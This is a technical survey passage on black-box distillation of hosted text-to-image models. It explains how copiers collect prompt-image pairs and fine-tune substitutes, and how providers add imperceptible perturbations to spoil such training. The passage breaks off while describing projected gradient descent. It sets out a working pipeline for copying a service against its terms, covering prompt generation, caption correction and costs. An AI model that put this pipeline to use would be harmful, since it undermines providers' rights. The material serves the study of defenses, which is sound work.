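# Black-box distillation of text-to-image models, and defenses that make collected outputs less useful for training

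## How a text-to-image service makes an image, and what its users can collect

Black-box distillation of a text-to-image model means training a new image generator on prompts and images collected from an existing one. The existing generator, the service model, runs on its provider's computers. Users type a description and get a picture back, but they never see the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model can do. The new generator is the substitute. Many papers call the service model the teacher or source, and the substitute the student. If the substitute comes close to the service model, its owner avoids much of the expense of gathering and cleaning billions of captioned images and of the computation needed to learn from them.

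Large providers forbid this in their terms of use, but the terms don't make it impossible. In 2026 two research groups proposed changing every released image slightly, so that a customer sees no difference but a generator trained on the images turns out worse. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes WaveGuard, a separate network that alters the finished image. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the alteration inside the service model, in the network that produces the pixels.

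### One request, from prompt to picture

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators available on 1 October 2026. Most of them use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Some are hosted, such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Anyone can download and run others, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, so those have no secret weights to protect. Architectures vary and the hosted services disclose little about theirs, so the account below describes the standard design, and any one service may differ from it.

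Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced that design to save computation. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of them at every step. Latent diffusion first compresses images with a pair of networks, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a latent $z = E(x)$, a much smaller array of numbers. The decoder $D$ turns a latent back into an image, so that $D(E(x)) \approx x$. Compression by a factor of 8 per side, a common choice, leaves a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each. Encoding and decoding an image preserves what a viewer would notice but loses much of the faint, fine detail. A protective perturbation is also faint detail, so it has to survive similar processing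 to interfere with training.

A third network, the denoiser, learns to work on latents. Its training takes the latent $z_0$ of a captioned image and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

where $t$ sets how much noise there is. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ then has to guess the noise from the mixture, the level $t$ and the caption $y$, which a text encoder $\tau$ has turned into vectors. Training minimizes the squared error of the guess:

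$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right].$$

A network that can do this at every noise level can also start from pure noise and work backwards to a latent that fits a user's caption, such as "a red bicycle against a stone wall".

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors.
2. The service draws a latent of pure random noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in it, consulting the prompt vectors through cross-attention (a mechanism that lets each region of the latent weigh the words relevant to it), and a sampling rule removes part of that noise. The step then repeats, anywhere from 25 to 1,000 times in the early models that Rombach and colleagues discuss, and far fewer times in models built for speed.
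3. The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass, and the service sends the picture.

The user receives only the picture, while the weights, the starting noise, the noise estimates and all the latents, including the last one, stay on the provider's machines. Wang and colleagues therefore single out the decoder as the last component the provider controls before an output leaves the service. The provider cannot alter a picture once it is on a user's disk, but a change to the decoder's weights affects every picture without adding a step to the request. The decoder is the last part of the generator itself, though a provider can still process the finished pixels before sending them, as WaveGuard does.

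Some generators lack one or another of these parts. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes autoregressive models, which produce an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces text. It also describes hybrids, in which a token model plans the image and a diffusion model renders it, and a few transformers that work on raw pixels without an encoder. These differences matter little to somebody copying a service, because a prompt and its image make a usable training example whatever produced them, but they can limit which defenses a service can use. For example, RAPID alters a VAE decoder, so it does not directly apply to a pixel-space diffusion model, which has none.

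### What a user can collect

Each request yields one prompt-image pair, so a user who saves the pairs from $N$ requests has a dataset $\mathcal{D} = \{(p_i, x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$ of prompts $p_i$ and images $x_i$. Gao and colleagues write the rest of the copying process as $\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$, where the method $\mathcal{A}$ fine-tunes a public checkpoint (a pretrained generator that anyone can download) on the dataset to produce the substitute $\mathcal{S}$. This is black-box distillation in the strict sense, because the user gets only the pairs from the service.

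Such collections can be large. *Echo-4o* (2025) fine-tuned Bagel, an open multimodal model, on a dataset of about 180,000 images generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The pairs do not include the latent. If the substitute is also a latent diffusion model, its owner must run each collected picture $x$ through the substitute's encoder, $E_s$, and train on $E_s(x)$. Both 2026 defenses try to exploit this re-encoding. A change to $x$ that a viewer hardly notices can still change $E_s(x)$ substantially, and the substitute then learns from a latent that misrepresents the picture.

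### Distillation with access, and other kinds of copying

Most of the literature on "diffusion distillation" is about how the owner of a slow model, or anyone else who has its weights, can train a faster version of it. This training uses quantities that a public service never returns. *A Survey on Pre-Trained Diffusion Model Distillations* (Fan, Wu and Wu, 2025) sorts the methods by whether they match the slow model's outputs, match its whole path from noise to image, or add an adversarial loss.

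Progressive distillation makes the difference in access plain. The student learns to cover in one step the distance that the teacher covers in two. If $g_\theta$ is one teacher step and $f_\phi$ one student step, the loss is, with the time arguments left out,

$$\|f_\phi(z_t) - g_\theta(g_\theta(z_t))\|^2.$$

Each round of progressive distillation halves the number of sampling steps. Ordinary diffusion training uses the clean image as the network's target, but in progressive distillation the target is the value that would take the student in one step to where the teacher arrives in two (Salimans and Ho, 2022, *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*). Computing that value requires running the teacher on a noisy latent of one's choice, so an outsider who has only saved images can use only the clean image as a target.

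Distribution matching distillation does not require the student to follow the teacher's path, but it still requires the teacher's score at points the student generates. The score is the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable. Some of the output-based methods in the survey also need more than black-box access. Training a one-step student to map noise to the teacher's finished image requires the starting noise for each image, which a service does not return.

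Prompt stealing recovers the prompt behind a generated image. In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) do this with one module that infers the subject and another that detects the modifiers, the added phrases that shape the result. The attack harms the person who wrote the prompt and may also sell it. Black-box distillation differs because the attacker writes the prompts and wants the model's ability.

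Training-data extraction aims to recover images that a model memorized during training, and it can succeed without producing a working generator. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes generating many images and filtering them to recover over a thousand memorized ones, including company logos and photographs of individual people.

The closest earlier work to black-box distillation of text-to-image models is model extraction, which copies a model by querying it. Early studies mostly copied classifiers. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, extended the method to generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators that diffusion models have largely replaced. In one case study, they extracted a GAN trained on more than 3 million images, then transferred the copy's knowledge to new domains.

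### What each side can do

The two 2026 papers assume nearly the same setup. The attacker uses the public interface like any customer, chooses prompts freely, saves whatever comes back, and trains a substitute on it. Wang and colleagues set no limit on the number of queries, reasoning that a copy of a leading closed model would be worth a lot of money. But each substitute in their main tests trains on images from only 500 prompts, so the tests provide little direct evidence about an attacker with a collection as large as Echo-4o's.

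The defender owns the service and can retrain the decoder or the whole model, process images before release, or change any other part of the service. But the defender does not know which checkpoint the attacker's substitute model will start from, which encoder it will use, or how it will be fine-tuned. The defender therefore has to compute the perturbation using a surrogate, a public model or encoder that stands in for the unknown substitute. If the surrogate is a poor match for the substitute, the perturbation may have no effect.

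The defender has two goals. The first is service fidelity, meaning that a protected image should stay close to the one the service would otherwise have returned, with no visible color shift, noise or change of content. This goal is hard to relax because a distiller's requests look much like a customer's, and a provider that cannot tell them apart has to alter everyone's images. The second goal is to worsen the substitute model that the distiller trains on the images. Gao and colleagues add practicality as a third goal. Protection must be fast enough for a large volume of images, and the provider should be able to set an explicit perturbation budget, which limits how much any pixel may change.

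A fair test of whether a defense makes a substitute worse compares two substitutes with the same starting checkpoint and training recipe, one trained on unaltered outputs (clean-trained) and one on protected outputs (protected-trained). The difference in their performance is the effect of the defense.

### How to read the measurements

For service fidelity, each measure compares a protected image with its clean counterpart.

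| Measure | What it computes | Better for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Average squared pixel difference, on a logarithmic scale in decibels | Higher |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Agreement in brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows; 1 means identical | Higher |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Distance between the features that a pretrained vision network computes for the two images; 0 means identical | Lower |
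| CIEDE2000 | Color difference, by a formula designed to approximate human perception; 0 means identical | Lower |

PSNR is the easiest to interpret. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals $10 \log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error. Changing every color value in an image by 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30 decibels, and changing every value by 4/255 gives about 36.

A good score on one fidelity measure does not guarantee a good picture, so the measures are more informative together. When Wang and colleagues trained a protected decoder with only a limit on overall color difference, CIEDE2000 stayed at 1.94 but LPIPS rose to 0.376, compared with 0.043 under their full set of visual constraints.

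The directions of the metrics are easy to misread for the substitute, because the provider wants it to score badly. Gao and colleagues use CSD and ArtFID because they test one form of copying, the imitation of a painter's style. Wang and colleagues use the other four metrics.

| Measure | What it computes | Better for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Distance between the substitute's images and a reference set, taken as whole collections | Higher |
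| QAlign | Image quality as rated by a multimodal language model, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) | Lower |
| PickScore | Predicted human preference for an image, given its prompt | Lower |
| Aesthetic score | Predicted visual appeal, from the image alone | Lower |
| CSD (contrastive style descriptors) | Similarity in style between the substitute's images and the service model's | Lower |
| ArtFID | A style distance derived from FID, combined with a penalty for changed content | Higher |

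FID passes both collections through a pretrained network called Inception, summarizes the resulting features of each by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The usual version of FID uses 2,048 features, and its estimates from small samples tend to be too high. Wang and colleagues evaluate each substitute on only 500 prompts, so the difference between two substitutes in the same test is more trustworthy than either FID value alone. PickScore values in their tests range only from about 19 to 23, so a drop of one point is considerable.

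QAlign and the aesthetic score don't use the service model's images. They can show that a substitute makes poor images, but not whether it has learned the service's style, which is closer to what CSD measures. Both scores also need a baseline from a substitute trained on clean outputs, because distillation can lower image quality even without a defense. In one test, with the PixArt model as the service and animal faces as the subject, the substitute's QAlign score was 4.63 before distillation, 3.10 after training on clean outputs and 1.59 after training on outputs protected by RAPID. About half of the total drop happened without any defense, so only the drop from 3.10 to 1.59 counts as RAPID's effect.

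## How a substitute is trained from prompt-image pairs, and how much it learns

Somebody who wants to copy a text-to-image service usually downloads a public checkpoint and fine-tunes it on the service's images until it improves at whatever the service does well. Public checkpoints can already generate most things, so there is little reason to train from scratch, and the collection of images can be small. The substitutes below learned from 40,000 to 180,000 images. By comparison, the developers of the open generator Boogu-Image trained it from scratch on 208.62 million unique images, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) puts the theoretical cost of training the base model at about $400,000.

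The best-documented cases come from open research. Several groups queried OpenAI's GPT-4o, published the prompt-image pairs, and reported what a public model learned from them. A competitor could follow the same steps in secret, so these papers are the best evidence of how much a substitute learns.

### Copying models by query, before text-to-image services

The idea of copying a model by querying it is about a decade old. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues attacked services that return a classifier's confidence along with its answer. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression, so that its confidence for an input $u$ is $c = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot u+b)})$. Then

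$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = w\cdot u + b,$$

which is a linear equation in the unknown weights. With $d$ input features, $d+1$ suitable queries recover the model exactly. Neural networks rarely allow such a shortcut, so later attackers mostly trained imitations. For *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz sent a black-box classifier images that need not resemble its training data, trained a new network on the probabilities that came back, and got a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30. Hu and Pang's work on GANs moved from labels to pictures, since a query to a GAN returns a random sample. A text-to-image service gives the copier more control than that, because the prompt determines the subject. But each answer is still only one of the many pictures that would fit the prompt.

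### Prompts, images and captions

In their 2026 survey, Wu, Yang and colleagues call the practice "frontier model distillation" and describe a pipeline that most projects share. A language model writes the prompts, and the service generates images from them. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then corrects any text that does not match its image. Developers then fine-tune the substitute on these pairs.

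A language model can easily write tens of thousands of prompts, but keeping them varied takes some design. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) used two methods in *ShareGPT-4o-Image*. First, they defined six attributes, including object, background, style and lighting, drew the object from 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each combination into a natural sentence. Second, they gave Gemini real images to describe, so that some prompts would read like descriptions of ordinary scenes.

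In *OpenGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) started with a list of abilities they wanted a model to gain. For each ability, they wrote sentence templates, filled them from pools of objects, relations and qualifiers, and graded the resulting prompts by difficulty. Of the 40,000 generation prompts, 13,000 cover style, 10,000 scientific imagery, 8,000 spatial reasoning, 6,000 complex instructions and 3,000 text inside images.

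Collecting the images is the simple part. A script sends each prompt to the service, saves the returned image, and retries after an error.

The harder problem is that the service doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. Asked for four watches, it may draw three, and a substitute trained on this pair learns something false about the word "four". *Echo-4o* describes a GPT-4o substitute of the same name, built on the open model Bagel, and corrects such pairs by editing the text, under the rule "There are no invalid images, only invalid text". Changing "four" to "three" and keeping the picture makes the pair a correct example of three watches, so the query isn't wasted.

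Caption correction can keep the substitute from learning the service's mistakes in following prompts, because the corrected caption describes the image even where the image doesn't match the original prompt. In principle, a substitute could end up following some kinds of prompt more reliably than the service that generated its training images.

The alternative is to check each image against its prompt and train only on those that pass. For Pico-Banana-400K, a dataset of image edits, Wu, Yang and colleagues had a Gemini model score every result on four criteria and kept those above a threshold. How well the image followed the instruction counted for 40% of the score. Rejected images still cost money, so checking raises the price of each usable example.

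A copier can also write several captions for each image. *NanoFLUX* (Chavhan, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) did this when compressing an open model for use on phones. Each image had short, medium and long descriptions, a set of tags and a very detailed caption, and training picked one at random each time. The project had full access to the original model, but captioning needs only the images, so an outsider could do the same with a service's outputs.

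### The training loss, and where a perturbation enters it

Fine-tuning continues the checkpoint's ordinary training on the new pairs. Let $E_s$ be the substitute's image encoder, $\tau_s$ its text encoder and $\phi$ the weights that training adjusts. For a collected image $x$ with caption $p$, a substitute of the noise-predicting kind minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(\alpha_t E_s(x) + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; t,\; \tau_s(p))\|^2\,\right].$$

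This is the standard denoising loss, with the latent of the collected image in place of the latent of a photograph. Many newer generators, including Bagel, use flow matching, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)E_s(x) + t\epsilon$. The network $v_\phi$ learns the velocity, which is the direction from the image latent to the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|v_\phi(z_t, t, \tau_s(p)) - (\epsilon - E_s(x))\|^2\,\right].$$

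To generate, the model starts from noise and follows the velocity backwards.

In both formulas the collected image appears only as $E_s(x)$. A provider that wants to interfere with training by altering the picture therefore has to change what this encoder produces. Suppose the service adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, and write the resulting change in the latent as

$$\Delta = E_s(x+\delta) - E_s(x).$$

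If the provider's perturbation shifts an image's latent by $\Delta$, then in flow matching the network's input shifts by $(1-t)\Delta$ and its target by $-\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is zero, the perturbation has no effect on training. If $\Delta$ is large, the substitute learns to produce latents that decode to something other than the picture the customer saw. When the network predicts noise instead, only its input changes, by $\alpha_t\Delta$, but the outcome is similar. To separate the noise from the latent, the network has to infer the latent, which is now the altered one.

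The formulas also suggest that perturbations should do the most damage when they shift many images in the same direction. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average target for each input. When $t$ is close to 1, the input is almost pure noise, so the network relies mostly on the caption and predicts an average over all images with the same or a similar caption. If $\Delta$ points in unrelated directions for different images, much of it cancels in this average, but a shift that recurs across images does not. At low noise levels, the input retains most of the latent, so even irregular shifts affect what the network learns.

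The provider has no such control over the captions, because the substitute's owner supplies them and can rewrite them. The owner usually doesn't train the encoder. Echo-4o, for example, trained every component of Bagel except the VAE for 24,000 steps. A defender whose surrogate encoder matches the substitute's can therefore compute $\Delta$ in advance.

Not every substitute works on continuous latents. Janus-4o, the model that Chen, Cai and colleagues trained on their pairs, is autoregressive. It converts each picture into a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from a fixed codebook, and learns to predict every token from the prompt $S$ and the tokens before it, with the loss

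$$-\sum_i \log P_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i}, S).$$

Against such a model, a perturbation acts only if it is strong enough to change which codebook entries the encoder selects.

*NanoFLUX* used a training signal that a black-box copier lacks. Its student also trained on images from the model it was copying, but the target at each noisy latent was the original model's own velocity prediction, $f_T(z_t, t, p)$, instead of $\epsilon - E_s(x)$. That prediction approximates the average target over all the images that could underlie the noisy latent, whereas a saved image gives one random sample of the targets being averaged. Each example therefore gives a black-box student a noisier training signal, which can be offset only with more pairs or a better starting checkpoint.

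### Janus-4o and Echo-4o

Most published results for these substitutes come from two benchmarks of prompt following. GenEval uses short prompts about a few objects, such as "an orange television and a green bow". An object detector checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, color and position, and the score is an average over six categories, from 0 to 1. DPG-Bench uses 1,065 long descriptions, each split into separate requirements. A vision-language model judges whether the image meets them, and the score is out of 100.

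ShareGPT-4o-Image contains 45,000 text-to-image pairs and 46,000 editing examples. Each editing example has a source image, an instruction and GPT-4o's edited version. Chen, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Janus-Pro-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for three passes over this data, which took 6 hours on 8 Nvidia A800 GPUs. The model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.80 on GenEval and from 84.12 to 85.71 on DPG-Bench. Most of the GenEval gain was in scenes with two objects (0.85 to 0.92) and in giving each object its own color (0.58 to 0.70).

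These gains are modest, and the first is uncertain. Its 0.76 baseline comes from the team's own rerun of Janus-Pro, but other papers, including *Echo-4o*, list Janus-Pro at 0.80, the same score Janus-4o reached after training. The rerun is a fair baseline because it tests both models under the same set-up, but the gain of 0.04 is no larger than the disagreement over Janus-Pro's score. The DPG-Bench baseline is more consistent (84.12 in the rerun, 84.19 elsewhere).

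Chen, Cai and colleagues also compared the two models on 52 prompts taken from real Twitter posts. The only evaluator clearly preferred Janus-4o, choosing it for 27 prompts (51.9%) and Janus-Pro for 11 (21.2%), and called the rest ties.

Editing is stronger evidence that the substitute learned something new, because Janus-Pro could not edit images before training. Afterward, it scored 3.26 on ImgEdit-Bench, slightly above the 3.17 scored by Step1X-Edit, an open editing model trained on a million examples. Chen, Bai and colleagues report a much higher score of 4.20 for GPT-4o. The two papers' scores for the same older models differ by at most 0.22, which is too little to explain GPT-4o's lead.

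Echo-4o was trained on a larger and more deliberately chosen dataset. Of its roughly 179,000 examples, 68,000 have prompts with several objects and attributes, and 38,000 show things not found in photographs, such as a cube-shaped soccer ball. The other 73,000 combine two to four input images into one, so only about 106,000 are strictly prompt-image pairs. The next table compares Bagel before training, Bagel after training (Echo-4o), and GPT-4o.

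| Benchmark | Bagel | Echo-4o | GPT-4o | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 | Above GPT-4o |
| DPG-Bench | 85.07 | 86.07 | 85.15 | Above GPT-4o |
| GenEval++ | 0.371 | 0.679 | 0.739 | 84% |
| Imagine-Bench (surreal prompts) | 6.20 | 7.80 | 8.56 | 68% |
| OmniContext (several input images) | 5.55 | 8.09 | 8.75 | 79% |

GPT-4o's DPG-Bench score comes from *Boogu-Image-0.1*, which lists the model as GPT-Image-1, the name OpenAI used when it offered the same generator to developers. The other figures are from *Echo-4o*.

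The GenEval++ row is the most informative but needs the most careful interpretation. Echo-4o's developers built the benchmark as a harder GenEval, with 280 prompts in seven categories of 40. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 looks at each image and passes it only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. The category scores are all multiples of 1/40, so they appear to be simple pass counts, which total 104 for Bagel, 190 for Echo-4o and 207 for GPT-4o. Echo-4o's improvement over Bagel is far too large to be chance. The estimate that it closed 84% of the gap between Bagel and GPT-4o is much less precise, because it depends on the 17-pass difference between Echo-4o and GPT-4o. If each prompt counts as an independent trial, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 65% to 100%.

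The gains are also uneven. On prompts that combine color and position, Echo-4o rose from 0.325 to 0.775, above GPT-4o's 0.625. On plain counting it fell from 0.600 to 0.575, a loss of one image out of 40, but GPT-4o scored only 0.675 there, so Echo-4o had little to gain from imitating it. Caption correction might explain why Echo-4o beat GPT-4o on color and position, since the training images matched their corrected captions more often than GPT-4o's images matched their prompts, but no experiment isolates the effect of that step.

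### Why the choice of prompts matters

A direct comparison of the two datasets, whose images come from the same service, suggests that the prompts matter a good deal. Echo-4o's developers fine-tuned Bagel on each dataset with identical settings until training converged. ShareGPT-4o-Image raised Bagel's GenEval score from 0.820 to 0.838, while Echo-4o-Image raised it to 0.895, about four times the gain.

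Their explanation is that many ShareGPT-4o-Image prompts describe existing real-world images, so GPT-4o redrew scenes that were already common in Bagel's training data. Echo-4o-Image concentrates on combinations that are rare in photographs, such as "eight red apples", since pictures of one or two apples are much more common. GPT-4o also tends to place such objects against a plain background, so the images contain fewer things that the prompt doesn't mention and that could interfere with training.

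This is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the prompts. Echo-4o-Image has more than twice as many text-to-image pairs. It also contains tens of thousands of prompts in GenEval's format, built from templates that vary object, color, number and position. Training on the test's format probably accounts for some of the 0.895. The problem is worse for GenEval++, because the same people wrote the test and the training templates. Like GenEval++ prompts, a typical training prompt (a television, a bow and a screwdriver, each in its own color) differs from GenEval's hardest prompts by adding an object.

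Size probably explains less of the difference than format does. Chen, Bai and colleagues trained an open model called UniWorld-V1 on 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 of their examples. Its average score on two benchmarks rose each time, but the last 10,000 examples added little, and the team stopped at 40,000. If gains flatten that early, doubling a collection with more prompts of the same kind probably would not quadruple the gains.

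Chen, Bai and colleagues also compared their dataset with ShareGPT-4o-Image, using UniWorld-V1 as the base for both. Their dataset scored 1.2% higher on GenEval and 1.1% higher on DPG-Bench, a much smaller margin than Echo-4o's. Makers of rival datasets ran both this comparison and Echo-4o's, so a neutral one would be useful.

The starting checkpoint matters as well. After training on the OpenGPT-4o-Image generation data, four open models improved on GenEval by very different amounts:

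| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmon | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| OmniGen | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Harmon gained the most, and finished above GPT-4o's 0.84. Chen, Bai and colleagues suspect that its efficient architecture and small size (1.5 billion parameters) made it quick to adapt. OmniGen started lower and gained only 0.03, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain Harmon's gain. A single experiment with one dataset and one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of what a determined copier could achieve, since the copier can try several checkpoints and keep the best. The same caution applies to tests of defenses, which use much smaller substitutes than these.

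### What the benchmark scores miss

These benchmarks measure whether the requested items appear in the picture. A high score shows that a substitute has learned to include them, but not how close it has come to the service in other respects. In the first two rows of the Echo-4o table, a fine-tuned public model scores higher than GPT-4o. Janus-4o also scores higher than GPT-4o on DPG-Bench, with 85.71 against 85.15. Few people who used these models would say that either substitute is the better image generator.

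*Boogu-Image-0.1* argues that both benchmarks no longer measure real ability. It compares six recent generators' benchmark scores with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote between pairs of anonymous outputs. GPT-Image-2 had the highest LMArena rating of the six but ranked in the middle on both benchmarks. The paper also reports that an experimental version of its model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the released version, which the developers consider stronger, scored 0.85. It attributes these mismatches to artificial prompts, scores too close to the maximum, and test prompts that have leaked into training data.

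Their fuller results support the argument better for DPG-Bench than for GenEval. GPT-Image-2 ranks 13th of 17 models on DPG-Bench, with 85.98 to Echo-4o's 86.07, but second of 14 on GenEval. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA-Image*, treat both benchmarks as supplementary for the same reasons, but they credit the Boogu report for the argument, so this is more agreement than independent confirmation.

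Some evidence for transfer doesn't depend on these two benchmarks. Echo-4o also improved on GenEval++ and Imagine-Bench, which still rank GPT-4o first, as one would expect of valid tests. But both use an OpenAI model as judge, and GPT-4o also generated Imagine-Bench's checklists for a successful image. A judge from the same family as the source model may give higher scores to images in the source's style. Votes from many people, on prompts that nobody involved in the training wrote, would be stronger evidence.

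Several abilities have no published evidence of transfer. Text inside images is the clearest case because the original gap was so wide. LongText-Bench tests whether a generator can write a long passage legibly, with 1 as a perfect score. Chen, Chen and colleagues list English scores of 0.956 for GPT-Image-1, 0.373 for Bagel and 0.019 for Janus-Pro. Neither the Janus-4o nor the Echo-4o paper reports a text-rendering score for its substitute, so readers can't tell from these papers whether training on tens of thousands of GPT-4o images narrowed that gap. OpenGPT-4o-Image includes 3,000 pairs for text rendering, but the paper supports its claim of improvement only with sample pictures.

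Training on generated images may even make a substitute's pictures less photorealistic. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that training mostly on real images improved standard benchmark scores more slowly at first but eventually produced more realistic pictures, and they kept the share of real images above 70% throughout fine-tuning. They give no side-by-side figures. According to Wu, Yang and colleagues, the makers of LongCat-Image traced a "plastic" or "greasy" look to even a small share of AI-made images in the early stages of training. The makers of Z-Image refuse to train on outputs from closed models, arguing that errors accumulate and pictures become more alike when models train on one another's outputs. Someone who trains a substitute on GPT-4o's images to improve its prompt following might therefore have to accept some of GPT-4o's look as well.

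Wu, Yang and colleagues say that the source model limits the quality a substitute can reach. That seems right for the pictures' appearance, since the substitute is trained on nothing better than the service's own output. The limit is less strict for prompt following, because corrected captions can match the pictures better than the original prompts did.

It is also hard to say how much of the measured gain came from GPT-4o. The main comparisons are between a fine-tuned model and either the same model without the extra training or one trained on another set of GPT-4o images. A better control would use an open generator to illustrate the same prompts, correct the captions in the same way, and train the same checkpoint on the result. If most of the gain remained, the prompts and captions would account for most of it, and a provider that spoiled its images would be protecting less than it hoped.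 The studies measure how well the substitute performs a task, which is what a rival product needs, but none of them compares its images with GPT-4o's for the same prompt to see how closely they match.

### What a collection costs

The best public figure for the cost of a project comes from image editing. Wu, Yang and colleagues report that Pico-Banana-400K, a set of 386,000 edits made with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, cost about $100,000 in API fees, or roughly 26 cents per example kept. At that rate, the collections above would cost as follows.

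| Collection | Images | Cost at 26 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT-4o-Image, text-to-image part | 45,000 | about $11,700 |
| ShareGPT-4o-Image, complete | 91,000 | about $23,600 |
| Echo-4o-Image | 180,000 | about $46,600 |

These estimates come from one project's spending, not a provider's price list. The Pico-Banana bill covers failed attempts as well as successes, and may include the language models that wrote the instructions and graded the results. Costs could be lower for plain text-to-image requests and higher for high-resolution images from a top model.

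Even so, the images are the main expense. Fine-tuning Janus-4o took 48 GPU-hours, which costs a few hundred dollars at most at ordinary rental prices. All of Echo-4o-Image would cost about an eighth of the $400,000 that Boogu-Image's developers estimate for training their base model, a figure that excludes staff and data. But this comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the money only improves Bagel, a free model that someone else had already paid to train.

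Some pairs are free to collect. JourneyDB, a 2023 collection of about 4 million generated images, consists mostly of pictures that users of the hosted service Midjourney had made and posted with their prompts. Published collections also stay in use for years. The training data for *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (October 2026), a combined language and image model, still includes JourneyDB, ShareGPT-4o-Image and a set of 1.5 million GPT-made edits, as small parts of a mix with 127 million text-to-image examples. The images in those three collections come from generators of 2025 or earlier, as do the images behind all the results above. Those results don't show how much a substitute would learn from GPT Image 2.5 or Nano Banana Pro. The wider gap between those models and a given checkpoint could make the gains larger or harder to achieve.

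A protective perturbation can affect only the images a service releases after the provider starts using it. Images that customers saved earlier remain clean, and anyone who has copies can train on them without querying the service.

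## Computing a perturbation for each image, and what that costs a live service

Per-image optimization, the usual way to compute a protective perturbation $\delta$, is older than the work on distillation. It computes a separate perturbation for each picture through many small corrections. In 2023 several research groups used it in tools that let artists and private individuals alter their pictures before posting them, so that other people's image generators would fail to imitate or edit them. WaveGuard and RAPID grew out of this work, but both abandon per-image optimization because it is too slow for a service.

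### How a faint change can move a latent far

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that misleads a neural network. Researchers first studied these perturbations in classifiers, which can mislabel a perturbed image that looks unaltered to a person. This works largely because an image contains so many values.

Let $\hat{E}$ be the encoder of the defender's surrogate. For small changes it behaves almost like a linear function, so $\hat{E}(x+\delta) \approx \hat{E}(x) + J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivative of each latent number with respect to each color value in the image. Suppose the defender wants to push the latent in some direction $u$. The distance it moves that way is

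$$u^\top J\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g = J^\top u.$$

If no color value may change by more than $b$, the sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ has size $b$ and the same sign as $g_i$, which gives $b\sum_i |g_i|$. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the typical total is $b\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. When the derivatives are of similar size, the first total is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the second. A 512-by-512 image has 786,432 color values, so a computed perturbation can push the latent nearly 900 times as far in the chosen direction as random noise of the same size.

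Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, compared random noise with perturbations computed against the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the model to edit photographs, repeated each edit on an altered copy, and measured how similar the two results were. Over 60 edits, the average SSIM was 0.75 for copies with random noise and 0.58 for copies with a computed perturbation of the same maximum strength.

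According to *Glaze* (2023), which describes a tool for painters and illustrators, latents in image generators are harder to shift than the features inside a classifier. A generator's latent has to retain objects, positions, colors and style well enough to rebuild the picture, while a face-recognition network keeps mainly what identifies a person. The same shift therefore takes a larger perturbation to the image when the target is a generator.

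### One run of the gradient loop

The defender has to solve a constrained optimization problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le b.$$

Here $L$ is a loss that falls as the perturbation becomes more harmful to a model, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any color value, and $b$ is the perturbation budget. The linear approximation is accurate only near the original image, so one calculation rarely finds the best perturbation. The standard algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), recalculates the derivatives after every small move. Salman and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps. With those settings, the loop runs as follows.

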